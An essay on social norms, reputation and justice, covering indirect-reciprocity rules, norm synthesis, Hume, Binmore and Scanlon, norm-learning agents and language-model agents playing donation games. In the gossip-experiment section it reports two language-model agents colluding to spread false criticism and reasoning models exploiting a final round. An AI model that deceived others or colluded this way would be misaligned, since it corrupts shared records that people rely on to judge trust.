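Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, start from approval and disapproval, which they call sanctions. They define a convention as a pattern that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. To test whether saying "hello" on the phone is one, imagine rewriting a person's memories so that everybody had always said "duck duck duck" instead. If the person would now say that too, "hello" was a convention. A norm is a behaviour that people encourage through a convention of sanctioning, one that holds among strangers and not just among friends. The sanction works through memory:

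p(action | memory that includes the disapproval) < p(action | memory without it)

The person doesn't have to be the target. Hearing that somebody else got an earful for jumping the queue is enough.

Computer scientists who build multi-agent systems, in which many programs share an environment, usually define a norm more simply, as an explicit list of what each agent must or must not do. *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, describes two ways to implement such a list. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as when a system lets only authorised users log in. Enforcement lets agents break the norm but sanctions them if they do.

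All of these definitions fit a busy queue, but they differ on unusual ones. Suppose nobody has ever jumped the queue at a certain shop, so nobody has ever objected. Malle and colleagues would still call queueing there a norm, because their definition doesn't include sanctions. Leibo and colleagues would need to find disapproval elsewhere, perhaps in gossip about other shops. And if a machine opens the counter to one ticket-holder at a time, the order of service is a norm in the engineer's sense even if the customers expect nothing of each other.

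### One slip, two reputations

Researchers often use the donation game to study how norms depend on the past. A donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c, say b = 3 and c = 1. If the two will never meet again, the recipient can't return the favour, and a donor who considers only this encounter does best to refuse. But if everyone refuses, nobody gains anything, whereas if everyone donated, each person would gain 2 from one turn as donor and one as recipient.

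Reputation can solve this problem, because a third person may reward the donor later. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) describes a social norm as a combination of two rules. The action rule tells a donor whether to help, and the assessment rule gives the donor a new standing, good or bad, depending on what the donor did and to whom. If x is the donor's standing and y the recipient's, then

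action = act(x, y)

new x = assess(action, x, y)

This is memory augmentation again, with one bit per person. Most of the research compares a handful of assessment rules, which *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) sets side by side.

| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
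| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Staying | Good | Bad | No change | No change |

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund introduced image scoring in 1998, originally with a score that went up or down by one point. Standing is an older idea, from the economist Robert Sugden's *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986).

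Suppose everyone starts in good standing and helps only people in good standing. A wants to help B but has left the money at home. Three more meetings follow.

| Meeting | Image scoring | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| A meets B | A fails to help and becomes bad | A fails to help and becomes bad |
| C meets A | C refuses and becomes bad | C refuses and stays good |
| D meets C | D refuses and becomes bad | D helps and stays good |
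| E meets D | E refuses and becomes bad | E helps and stays good |

Under image scoring, four people are now in bad standing because of one forgotten wallet. Under simple standing, only A is, and A can recover by helping the next person.

Image scoring takes only the action as input, so it must rate C's refusal of A the same as A's refusal of B and can't excuse C. Simple standing also takes the recipient's standing into account, so it can treat the two refusals differently. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) defines good standing recursively, much as Nozick defined a just holding. A person is in good standing after helping, or after refusing someone in bad standing. Whether C acted properly therefore depends on how A treated B, which depends on B's standing at the time, and so on. But a person in bad standing can regain good standing with a single act.

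Image scoring also gives C the wrong incentive. By refusing A, C saves 1 but loses the 3 that D would have given, so C does better to help A whatever A has done. But if people help those in bad standing, bad standing carries no penalty, and nobody has a reason to help. According to *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020), Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd showed in 2003 that image scoring is not evolutionarily stable once people make errors, whereas standing can be. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few people who adopt a different one can't do better and spread.

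### The leading eight

The same exercise can cover every rule of this type. The action and the two standings give eight possible cases, so there are 2⁸ assessment rules. An action rule has to cover four combinations of standings, so there are 2⁴ of those. That makes 4,096 pairs, as *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) counts them. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched them and found eight that keep cooperation stable, now known as the "leading eight". *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) lists what they have in common:

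- A good person helps a good person and stays good.
- Anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad.
- A good person refuses a bad person and stays good.
- A bad person helps a good person and becomes good again.

Three cases remain open: a good person who helps a bad one, a bad person who helps a bad one, and a bad person who refuses a bad one. A rule can judge each case either way, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. Simple standing, stern judging and staying are among them. Image scoring and shunning are not, because both condemn a good person for refusing a bad one. In the Japanese experiments by Yamamoto and colleagues, refusing someone with a bad record generally left the refuser's reputation unchanged, which is closest to staying.

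*A second-order stability analysis for the continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2022) notes that one of the eight has a two-player version called contrite tit-for-tat. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, each player copies the other's last move, so if A defects once by accident, the players take turns defecting from then on. Under the contrite version, A's accidental defection puts A in bad standing. B defects once in reply and keeps good standing, while A cooperates and accepts the loss. Both then cooperate again.

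People must also care enough about the future. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that, in a limiting case, learning agents can sustain all eight strategies if the discount factor γ exceeds c/b. This is roughly because refusing saves c now but loses b at the next encounter, which is worth γb today. With the numbers above, γ must be more than a third.

The stability result compares only people who follow different action rules while the community's assessment rule stays fixed, so it doesn't show that a community would adopt a good assessment rule. It also assumes that everyone agrees about who is good. If C thinks A is bad and D thinks A is good, D will see C's justified refusal to help A as unprovoked and condemn C. Christian Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that most of the leading eight stop being stable when people judge privately and sometimes misperceive what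 others do.

Good standing also isn't the same as having treated everyone justly. A's standing suffers because of an accident, and if B lies to the server, strangers may refuse to help B. B can then recover by helping anyone, even if the person B wronged gets nothing. As with the circle of thefts, one record per person can't show who owes what to whom.

It is also unclear whether people apply these norms to machines. In a 2019 experiment by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but lost this advantage when players knew they were playing with bots. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that people expected artificial partners to cooperate about as much as human ones, yet were more willing to exploit them. If people lose no standing by refusing to help a machine, a machine that follows one of the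 leading eight can end up helping people who never help it. That may be harmless if the machine has no claims of its own, but not if it is collecting a doughnut for B. Both experiments came before today's AI assistants, and people's habits may have changed since.

### Norms that remember whose turn it is

Standing keeps a record about each person. A norm can also keep a record of its own, so that what it forbids changes with the history. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, call this a dynamic norm. It has a finite set of internal states and two rules:

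forbidden actions = δₙ(s, q)

next q = δᵤ(q, s)

where s is the situation and q is the norm's internal state. A static norm has only one internal state, so whatever it forbids in a situation, it forbids every time that situation comes up. (A reward machine has the same structure, but it outputs a number instead of a set of forbidden actions.)

Their main example is close to the doughnut shop. One producer can supply one customer at a time, and two customers keep asking. The situation is the same whenever both are waiting, and a norm must always allow some action, so only three static norms are possible. One forbids serving A, so A is never served. Another forbids serving B, so B is never served. The third forbids neither, so the producer may serve A every time. No static norm can therefore guarantee that both customers get served, but a dynamic norm can, using two internal states, "A's turn"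 and "B's turn".

Alechina and colleagues write such norms as Mealy machines, which are finite automata that produce an output at each step. The output is a list of pairs, each naming an agent and an action that agent may not take now. Their examples include norms against greeting someone you have already met that day and against running an experiment before getting ethical approval. A norm that forbids an action once some event has happened twice needs only three internal states, for zero, one, and two or more occurrences.

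An algorithm can also find the norm. In norm synthesis, the designer supplies a model of the system and an objective in temporal logic, and the algorithm determines whether any norm would achieve the objective. Alechina and colleagues treat this as a search for a strategy in a related game, as if an extra player chose what to prohibit. In their small example, agent 2 can either wait or ask agent 1 to work, and the objective is that agent 1 can rest for two steps after each piece of work. Without a norm, agent 2 can keep asking forever. A norm based on a count of steps solves the problem by forbidding agent 2 to ask again until agent 1 has rested for two steps.

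The objectives can specify what agents are able to do. For example, a designer may want to prevent a group of young offenders from organising a street race while leaving ambulances free to speed. Forbidding everyone to drive fast would stop the race but also slow the ambulances, so the norm has to single out the offenders. The algorithm will produce such an unequal norm whenever the norm meets the objective, whether or not the difference between the groups justifies treating them differently.

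With the logic that Huang and colleagues use, the worst-case time to synthesize a norm grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the norm may need exponentially many internal states. The logic that Alechina and colleagues use can express more about what groups are able to achieve, but the worst-case time is typically doubly or triply exponential. *The Complexity of Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Logan, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from recorded histories, each labelled by whether it meets the objective. Somebody could label histories as just or unjust and look for a norm that separates them, but even this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

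A newcomer may also struggle to tell which norm is in force. Suppose the shop serves customers either in a fixed rotation or in the order they asked. If everyone asks again straight after eating, both norms produce the same history forever. Huang and colleagues show that a newcomer who can cancel a request and ask again can tell the norms apart, because doing so changes a customer's place in the queue but not in the rotation.

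These methods find a norm for whatever objective the designer specifies, so the same algorithm that ensures B gets served could also be used to ensure B is never served.

### Is justice just a convention that works?

On one view, justice consists in the conventions people actually live by, so a designer has nothing beyond them to get right. David Hume gave the classic version in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that before people settled on a practice of leaving each other's possessions alone, there was no property, so nobody could commit an injustice by taking something. Hume thought this practice could begin without a promise, as when two men row a boat and each pulls his oar because the other does.

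The economist Ken Binmore recast this idea in game theory in *Natural Justice* (2005). In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. No outsider enforces a whole society's rules, since police and judges are members with their own incentives, so only an equilibrium can last. Binmore therefore treats a social contract as an equilibrium that a society's members have settled on.

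Leibo and colleagues share much of this picture but don't equate norms with justice. They think that ways of settling conflicts hold a society together, rather than a hidden goal that all its members share, and they are wary of AI developers who look for such a goal. But in their theory, appropriate behaviour is not always good, since people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite evidence that colleagues ask women to do thankless tasks at work more often than they ask men, and that women volunteer for and agree to do more than their share of these tasks.

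Other philosophers judge norms by a standard that doesn't depend on whether anyone follows it. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society's basic institutions without knowing their own position in it. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. On Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that passes this test would forbid it. To test a norm, we therefore have to consider the objections of the people it burdens most.

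Scanlon also argued that people can wrong each other even where they share no convention. In his example, two strangers from different societies stand on opposite banks of a river, and each has the other's hunting weapon. One man leads the other to believe that he will get his boomerang back if he throws the spear across. The other man throws it, and the first walks off with both weapons. They share no practice of promising, but the man left without a weapon surely has a complaint. Hume's defenders can reply that our reaction comes from habits we learned in a society where people make promises. This reply is hard to test, because everyone who can understand the example grew up with such habits.

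### A stable norm that gives A nineteen times as much

The folk theorem makes the disagreement sharper. It applies when two people play the same game repeatedly and care enough about the future. For any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce, some equilibrium yields those payoffs, or payoffs as close to them as we like, provided each player gets more than the other could limit them to.

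Suppose A and B run neighbouring stalls, and each can help the other set up every morning. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5. If either breaks the norm, neither ever helps again.

| Norm | A's daily average | B's daily average |
|---|---|---|
| Both help every day | 4 | 4 |
| B helps every day, and A helps every fourth day | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Nobody helps | 0 | 0 |

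Under the second norm, A gets nineteen times as much as B. But B still gets more than nothing, so with a discount factor of 0.95, for example, B does better by continuing to help than by stopping. A has no reason to break the norm either. The second norm is therefore an equilibrium, just like the equal norm, even though B is far worse off under it and A gives only a small part of the help it could have given.

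Threats make even worse norms possible. Suppose A can damage B's stall at no cost to A, and each day of damage costs B 2. The norm is that B helps every day and A never does, and if B refuses, A damages the stall every day from then on. B loses 1 a day by complying but would lose 2 a day after refusing, so B complies and A never has to carry out the threat. A record of their actions would show only that B helped A every day. The objectionable part is A's policy, which includes what A would do if B refused.

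Real societies have had norms like these. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, builds a social order from the fable of the ant who refuses to feed an idle grasshopper. If there is a norm that everyone should work, the ant's refusal can count as just punishment instead of selfishness. Telling a first lapse from a repeated one requires a record of the past. Once some agents are strong enough to take others' food, the order can become feudal, where the weak must work and the strong need not. This order lasts if rents stay low enough and the weak learn to value deference.

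*Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studies learning programs that play a donation game, with 45 agents in one group and 5 in another. Stern judging supported cooperation that was fair to both groups, but judging agents more strictly within groups than between them often led to cooperation that benefited only the majority.

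A society usually has many possible equilibria, and Binmore argues that fairness exists to choose among them. When people have to settle on one, they ask what they would accept if they might turn out to be either party. With an even chance of being A or B, the second norm in the table gives an average of 2.5 a day and the equal norm gives 4, so both would pick the equal norm. Binmore adds that people in this position wouldn't gamble on an unequal norm with a higher average, because whoever lost would ask for another gamble, like the boy who wants his mother to toss the coin again, and there is no outsider to hold them to the first result.

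This reply lets a conventionalist criticise the second norm without appealing to anything beyond human practice. Its weak point is that it depends on how people compare A's gains with B's. Binmore thinks culture shapes these comparisons, and that over time they adjust until arguments about fairness lead to much the same result as bargaining from strength. If B's family has got by on 0.25 a day for generations, the community may come to count 0.25 as plenty for someone like B. Scanlon's test avoids this problem, because B's reason to reject the norm stays as strong when the neighbours stop noticing it.

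Binmore can reply that a standard is useless as a guide to reform if no equilibrium satisfies it. That is a good reason to check which norms people could sustain, but the equal norm passes that check too. So the second norm can't be just because everyone complies with it and would keep complying, unless B is entitled to no more than B can be made to accept.

### What norms contribute

A norm can still put a standard of justice into practice. If A and B have equal claims to the doughnuts, a norm of taking turns gives them equal shares without anyone calculating fairness scores, and either can point to a breach as soon as it happens. How well this works depends on the circumstances. If B is away every second day, strict alternation may give A everything.

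In other cases, justice requires nothing definite until a norm exists. Justice doesn't require shops to use queues instead of numbered tickets, and before a shop adopts either, B has no claim to be next. Once the shop has a queue and B has waited in it, B has that claim, and a server who calls someone else first wrongs B. Local norms must likewise supply many of the permitted steps in the inductive definition of a just history, including what counts as a payment, a promise or an apology. The same sequence of movements can be just in one town and unjust in another because people in the two towns were entitled to expect different things.

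But a norm creates such claims only if the norm itself is acceptable. One simple check is to swap the names. If the norm is that B helps every day and A every fourth day, swapping them produces a different norm, so the difference needs a reason that B couldn't reasonably reject, such as A being ill or having built both stalls. If there is no such reason, B does nothing unjust by staying at home one morning. The neighbours, following their norm, will still put B in bad standing and refuse to help, and under the rules of standing their refusals will count as justified. An artificial agent that learned only the neighbours' records would also refuse to help B.

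## What happens when artificial agents learn norms or principles of fairness?

Programs can pick up a norm in the same way, by learning to punish whatever the agents around them punish. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tested such agents in two simulated games. In one, sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by planting only one colour. But planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and the agents prefer different colours. Half get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green.

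An agent can zap others nearby. The first zap freezes its target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards takes 10 points from the target. Every agent receives a report of each zap and of each time an agent could have zapped but didn't. Each agent uses these reports to train a classifier, a program that sorts situations into those where the group would zap and those where it wouldn't. The agent then gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts that the group would disapprove, and a penalty for zapping when its classifier predicts that the group wouldn't. If the group happens to punish one colour early on, the bonus and penalty tend to strengthen that pattern.

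Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with otherwise similar ones that lacked the bonus. With it, the most common colour came to cover more than half of the field on average over twenty runs, and total reward rose, although the agents zapped one another just as often. Total reward also rose in the second game, where a group has to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. There, agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves did better than agents without the bonus, but not as well as those with the public record.

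The classifier receives only a single frame of the game. This is enough because agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and can turn grey when they eat, so each agent's appearance shows what it has recently been doing. It doesn't show what others had done to that agent beforehand. The classifier also has no information about why an agent fired. Agents sometimes zap a rival to get at a berry, and these zaps count as disapproval too, so an agent that learns only from who gets hit can mistake them for punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the first norm their agents learned was something as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a berry in view.

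Vinitsky and colleagues measured total reward and how uniformly the group planted, but not how the agents shared the reward. If a group settles on red, half of its members get twice as much from every berry as the other half. Some groups settled on blue, which was not the best color for any agent. They accept that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

### Punishing the harmless for practice

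In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) gave agents the rules and studied whether the agents would learn to enforce them. Eight agents at a time gather 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent gathers it, every further berry is worth 1 point instead of 4. The delay makes it very hard for an agent to work out which berry was poisonous.

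The experiment had three versions. The first had no rule. In the second, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent, so that it appeared to the others in a different colour. A punished agent lost 35 points whether or not it was marked. The punisher gained 15 points if the target was marked and lost 20 if it was not. The third version added a pointless rule that also marked agents for eating one harmless kind of berry.

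Without a rule, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With both the useful rule and the pointless one, they spent less time poisoned than with the useful rule alone, and they ended up eating fewer forbidden berries even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. Under the useful rule alone, some groups slipped back into punishing unmarked agents. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), the published version of this work, explains the pointless rule's benefit by treating punishment as a skill that the rule gives agents more chances to practise. But the advantage in total reward was clearest in the third and fourth tenths of training and had gone by the end.

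The record here is one bit per agent. It resembles standing, except that an agent clears it by being punished rather than by doing a good deed. An agent that has eaten ten forbidden berries since its last punishment has the same mark as one that has eaten a single berry. The 35 points go to whichever agent fires the successful shot. That agent needn't have been harmed, since even the poisonous berry harms only the agent that eats it.

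Köster and colleagues counted total reward, forbidden berries and punishments, so we don't know whether a few agents bore most of the burden. But we have reason to doubt that the pointless rule is just. A school that invented offences so that its prefects could practise punishing would owe the punished pupils an explanation, even if discipline improved for everybody. Defending the rule as the same for all and easy to obey works less well here than in a school, because nobody tells the agents the rule and they can't see their own marks, so they have to learn largely from the punishments.

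### When an unpaid debt looks like no debt

Agents can also learn norms without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), each agent assumes the others follow some shared set of rules and tries to infer those rules. A norm is a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it hasn't, which is the same form as a yes-or-no rule of justice. Norms can be prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, or obligations with a deadline, such as paying, within 30 steps, the agent who cleans the river.

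The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm)

Suppose you think there is a 5 percent chance that a norm protects other people's apples. You then see a hungry agent walk past ripe apples on someone else's land. If it would do this 90 percent of the time under the norm and 30 percent of the time without it, your confidence in the norm rises to 14 percent. After three such observations it is 59 percent, and after six it is 97 percent.

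In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It considered 68 candidate norms over 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from punishment by trial and error can need millions of steps. By the end it had accepted 83 percent of the five norms, but these made up only 32 percent of all the norms it accepted. Some of the extra norms followed logically from real ones. In other cases the learner mistook a regularity for a rule. For example, the cleaner kept the river from getting very dirty, and the learner inferred that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty.

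The learner did worst on the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, which is the closest thing in the experiment to a claim of justice. Its average confidence in this norm was 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples, which was hard, and the learner often concluded that the duty didn't exist. This is a serious problem for any agent that learns what people are due from what they get. Each missed payment strengthens the cleaner's complaint but makes the learner less confident that payment is owed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that better learners should distinguish a duty that people fail to meet from one that doesn't exist. A learner could, for example, check whether the farmer was trying to pay, though that wouldn't help with a farmer who had decided not to.

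Obligations were also hard to pass on. In another experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and when one died, a newcomer took over its role with almost no belief in any norm. The prohibition on overharvesting survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Newcomers saw fewer examples of the obligations, because each applied to only one role. Every ten steps, the agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, so they sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through.

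These agents see all of each other's actions, which is a much fuller record than a colour or a mark, but they mainly keep a probability for each norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that total reward was higher and a smaller share of apple fields dried up when the five norms were in force. They did not measure equality, so the results don't show whether the payments made up for the time the cleaner spent in the river.

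### Helping whoever is worst off

An agent that copies the conduct or punishments around it will copy unjust norms as readily as just ones. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, by Jessica Woodgate, Paul Marshall and Nirav Ajmeri, tries to avoid this by giving agents a principle of their own, maximin, which means making the worst-off member of a group as well off as possible. Woodgate and colleagues call these RAWL·E agents, after Rawls, who used maximin to judge a society's institutions rather than single acts such as sharing a berry.

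Four agents on a grid gather berries, which they can eat or throw to one another. In the "capabilities" harvest, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the "allotment" harvest, each agent has its own plot, and some plots grow more berries than others. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it could survive with its current health and the berries in its bag.

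After every action, the program compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after. If m is that minimum, the agent adds the following amount to its reward:

- +0.4 if m has risen
- 0 if m is unchanged
- −0.4 if m has fallen

The comparison agents had no such term, but both kinds of agent received a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent, so both had an incentive to share. Woodgate and colleagues also lowered the RAWL·E agents' rewards for finding and eating berries from 1 to 0.8, so that these agents wouldn't do better merely because they received more reward.

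Each agent keeps a list of "if this, then that" behaviours. It ranks them by how often it has used them and how much reward they brought, and discounts older ones. A behaviour counts as a norm once 90 percent of the agents share it, so in a group of four, all of them must share it. In one norm that emerged, an agent throws a berry if it has high health and a medium number of berries and its neighbour's well-being is low. In the allotment harvest, RAWL·E agents used cooperative norms of this kind about 42 times on average, and the comparison agents about 26 times.

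The table gives averages over 2,000 episodes. Inequality is the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality.

| | Allotment, comparison | Allotment, RAWL·E | Capabilities, comparison | Capabilities, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
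| Length of episode in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

In both harvests, inequality fell by around half and the worst-off agent's well-being rose by a third or more. In the allotment harvest the total rose too, so the worst-off did not gain only at the others' expense. However, the fewest berries eaten by any agent did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Well-being includes the berries in an agent's bag, so the worst-off agent had better prospects but hadn't clearly eaten more.

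We can't tell from this experiment whether maximin works better than, say, caring about total well-being, because the comparison agents got a reward for sharing but none for anyone else's well-being. The published settings also don't fit the results. Agents that start with 5 units of health and lose 0.01 per step can't die within the 50-step limit. Yet episodes lasted fewer than 50 steps on average, and they end early only if every agent has died. One of the listed settings is probably wrong. That doesn't affect the comparison if both groups used the same settings, but it makes the absolute figures hard to interpret.

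Unlike the other experiments, this one measured fairness, but RAWL·E agents judge states, not histories. Each judgement compares two consecutive moments and ignores how the worst-off agent became worst off. This does little harm in these harvests, because agents can't steal and are badly off mainly because of their height or plot, which they didn't choose. But suppose A could take B's berries. If B ended up worst off, the agents would have the same reason to help B whether A had robbed B or B had sat idle all day, and even after robbing B, A would have no more reason than any other agent to compensate B.

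The term depends only on whether the minimum rose or fell, not by how much, so it can also give a positive total reward when the minimum has not risen overall. If the minimum rises by 1 three times and then falls by 3, it ends where it started, but the rewards add up to 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.8. A reward equal to the change in the minimum would add up to 0.

Woodgate and colleagues describe the penalty in two ways. Under their formula, an agent loses 0.4 whenever the minimum falls, which can happen through no fault of its own because everyone's health declines at every step. Elsewhere they say it loses 0.4 only if it could have raised the minimum and chose to do something else. The second version is closer to a judgement of conduct because, like people's reactions to the 8/2 offers, it depends on an option that was passed over. But it still doesn't depend on whether A owed B anything.

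### Language models that gossip

The agents described so far learned from scratch in small simulated worlds. Agents built on large language models have already learned a great deal about human norms, and researchers have begun to put them into the same games. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight models play a version of the donation game in which no two agents meet more than once, so a selfish donor has a reason to help only if other agents will learn of it.

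In the main version, the recipient writes a public message about what the donor did, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Each agent's record of the past is its own memory and the log of everyone's messages. The agents were prompted to pursue their own interests. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no announced end to the game, the agents helped in the following shares of rounds.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
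|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip helped every model, but by very different amounts. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and the standard error for Qwen3 and Gemini was more than 20 percentage points.

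The record was also fairly robust to abuse. When one agent always refused to help and never gossiped, the others helped it less and less. Zhu and colleagues then added two agents who always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than this pair, because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

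The wording of the game strongly affected cooperation. If the prompt announced a last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, as game theory predicts for selfish players. Nobody needs a good reputation after the last round, so everyone refuses to help in it, which removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start. But the "endless" game was endless only in its description, since each agent acted as donor just four times. Cooperation also fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0 and didn't tell the agents which meant good.

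Their measures capture little about justice. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode, inequality was exactly 0.00 both with gossip, when every agent helped, and without it, when none did. They also measured reputation by image scoring, which lowers an agent's score even when its refusal to help is justified. An agent that accepts help throughout the game and then refuses to give it in the last round, because its reputation no longer matters, is following the theory, but most people would say it is taking advantage of the others.

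Other studies also found large differences between models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran a donation game over several generations, in which the most successful agents survived and new ones learned from their strategies. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than those of GPT-4o. When agents could pay to punish others, only the Claude societies gained from it. Results also varied between runs of the same model. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models play a repeated public-goods game, where everyone gains if all contribute but each does better by holding back. The models could choose whether to join a group whose members could punish. OpenAI's o1 reasoning models cooperated poorly, while some ordinary chat models kept cooperation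 high. Zhu and colleagues dispute that reasoning itself makes models selfish, since the reasoning models they tested cooperated when reputation made it worthwhile.

Language models may also act as the judges. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) models a population in which each person labels every other person good or bad after watching them help or refuse. The study found that language models largely agreed about how to judge someone who helps or refuses a person in good standing, but disagreed when the person was in bad standing. Simple standing, stern judging and shunning also differ on this point. Prompts could change the models' judgments. So whether a justified refusal counts against someone may depend on which company's model judges it and how the operator prompted that model.

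The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The finding that behavior depends on the prompt is likely to stay relevant longer than any particular score, because operators write the prompts for the agents they deploy.

### Who writes the record?

In a simulation, the program has a record of who did what, but elsewhere a history-based standard needs a record that the parties share and have reason to trust. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a database that all self-driving cars could read and add to, which would record each time a driver honked at somebody. But a honk may be a warning or simply rude, and the driver who honks isn't a neutral witness.

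Digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, solve part of the problem. If A promises B a doughnut, A can sign the promise, and when A delivers, B can sign a receipt. B can then prove that A made the promise, and A can prove that it was kept. Without a receipt, however, the record looks the same whether A never delivered or B took the doughnut and refused to sign. A third party could hold the doughnut until both sides confirm the exchange, but then A and B have to trust it.

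A perfect record of payments would still omit B's lie to the server, and someone would have to establish that it was a lie. The more a record includes, the more it intrudes on people's privacy and the more damage a false entry can do. Zhu and colleagues warn that reputation systems could unfairly exclude individuals, and call for ways to check whether the messages are true. Anyone with a bad entry also needs a way to contest it, because agents that refuse to deal with B give B no chance to show that the entry was wrong.

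### Names that cost nothing

A record of past behaviour is useful only if people can tell whom it is about. A person who cheats a neighbour will still be recognisable next week, but an operator can rename a program in seconds. Suppose an agent gains 3 points each time it cheats. If it can change its name freely, it can cheat everyone once, using a new name each time. If people refuse to help newcomers until they have given away 4 points, the agent loses more than it gains under each name, but every honest newcomer has to give away 4 points too.

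In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when names are free. They proposed free names that each person can obtain only once. For software, this works only if the name is tied to a person or company, because a limit of one name per program would restrict little when anyone can copy the program.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for particular instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, linked to information about the system and past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds ways of tying an agent's actions to the user or company behind it. A session identifier helps an investigator find out what happened, but it can't support a long-term reputation because the session ends, while the tie to a user or company lasts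 longer.

Some designs make names durable but let their owners sell them. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each agent an entry in an identity register and collects feedback about the agent in another. The entry is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation without earning it. The standard also doesn't prevent one operator from creating many agents that praise each other. The two liars in the gossip experiment did badly against most models, but we can't infer from that result what would happen with two thousand.

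### Does a successor owe its predecessor's debts?

Even an agent with a reliable name can change in ways that people can't. Suppose A owes B a doughnut, and A's operator makes ten copies of A. The legal rule for people who share a debt, called joint and several liability, fits this case well. B can demand the doughnut from any of the copies, and once one of them hands it over, the debt is gone. B can't claim ten doughnuts, which would be absurd, and no copy can refuse by saying that another one owes it, which would be unfair.

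Reputation doesn't divide in the same way, because the copies all run the same program. If one lied to the server, the others would probably have lied in the same situation, so the lie is a reason to distrust all ten. But copies with different instructions may behave differently, as the language-model experiments show, so their records should include both the instructions and the model.

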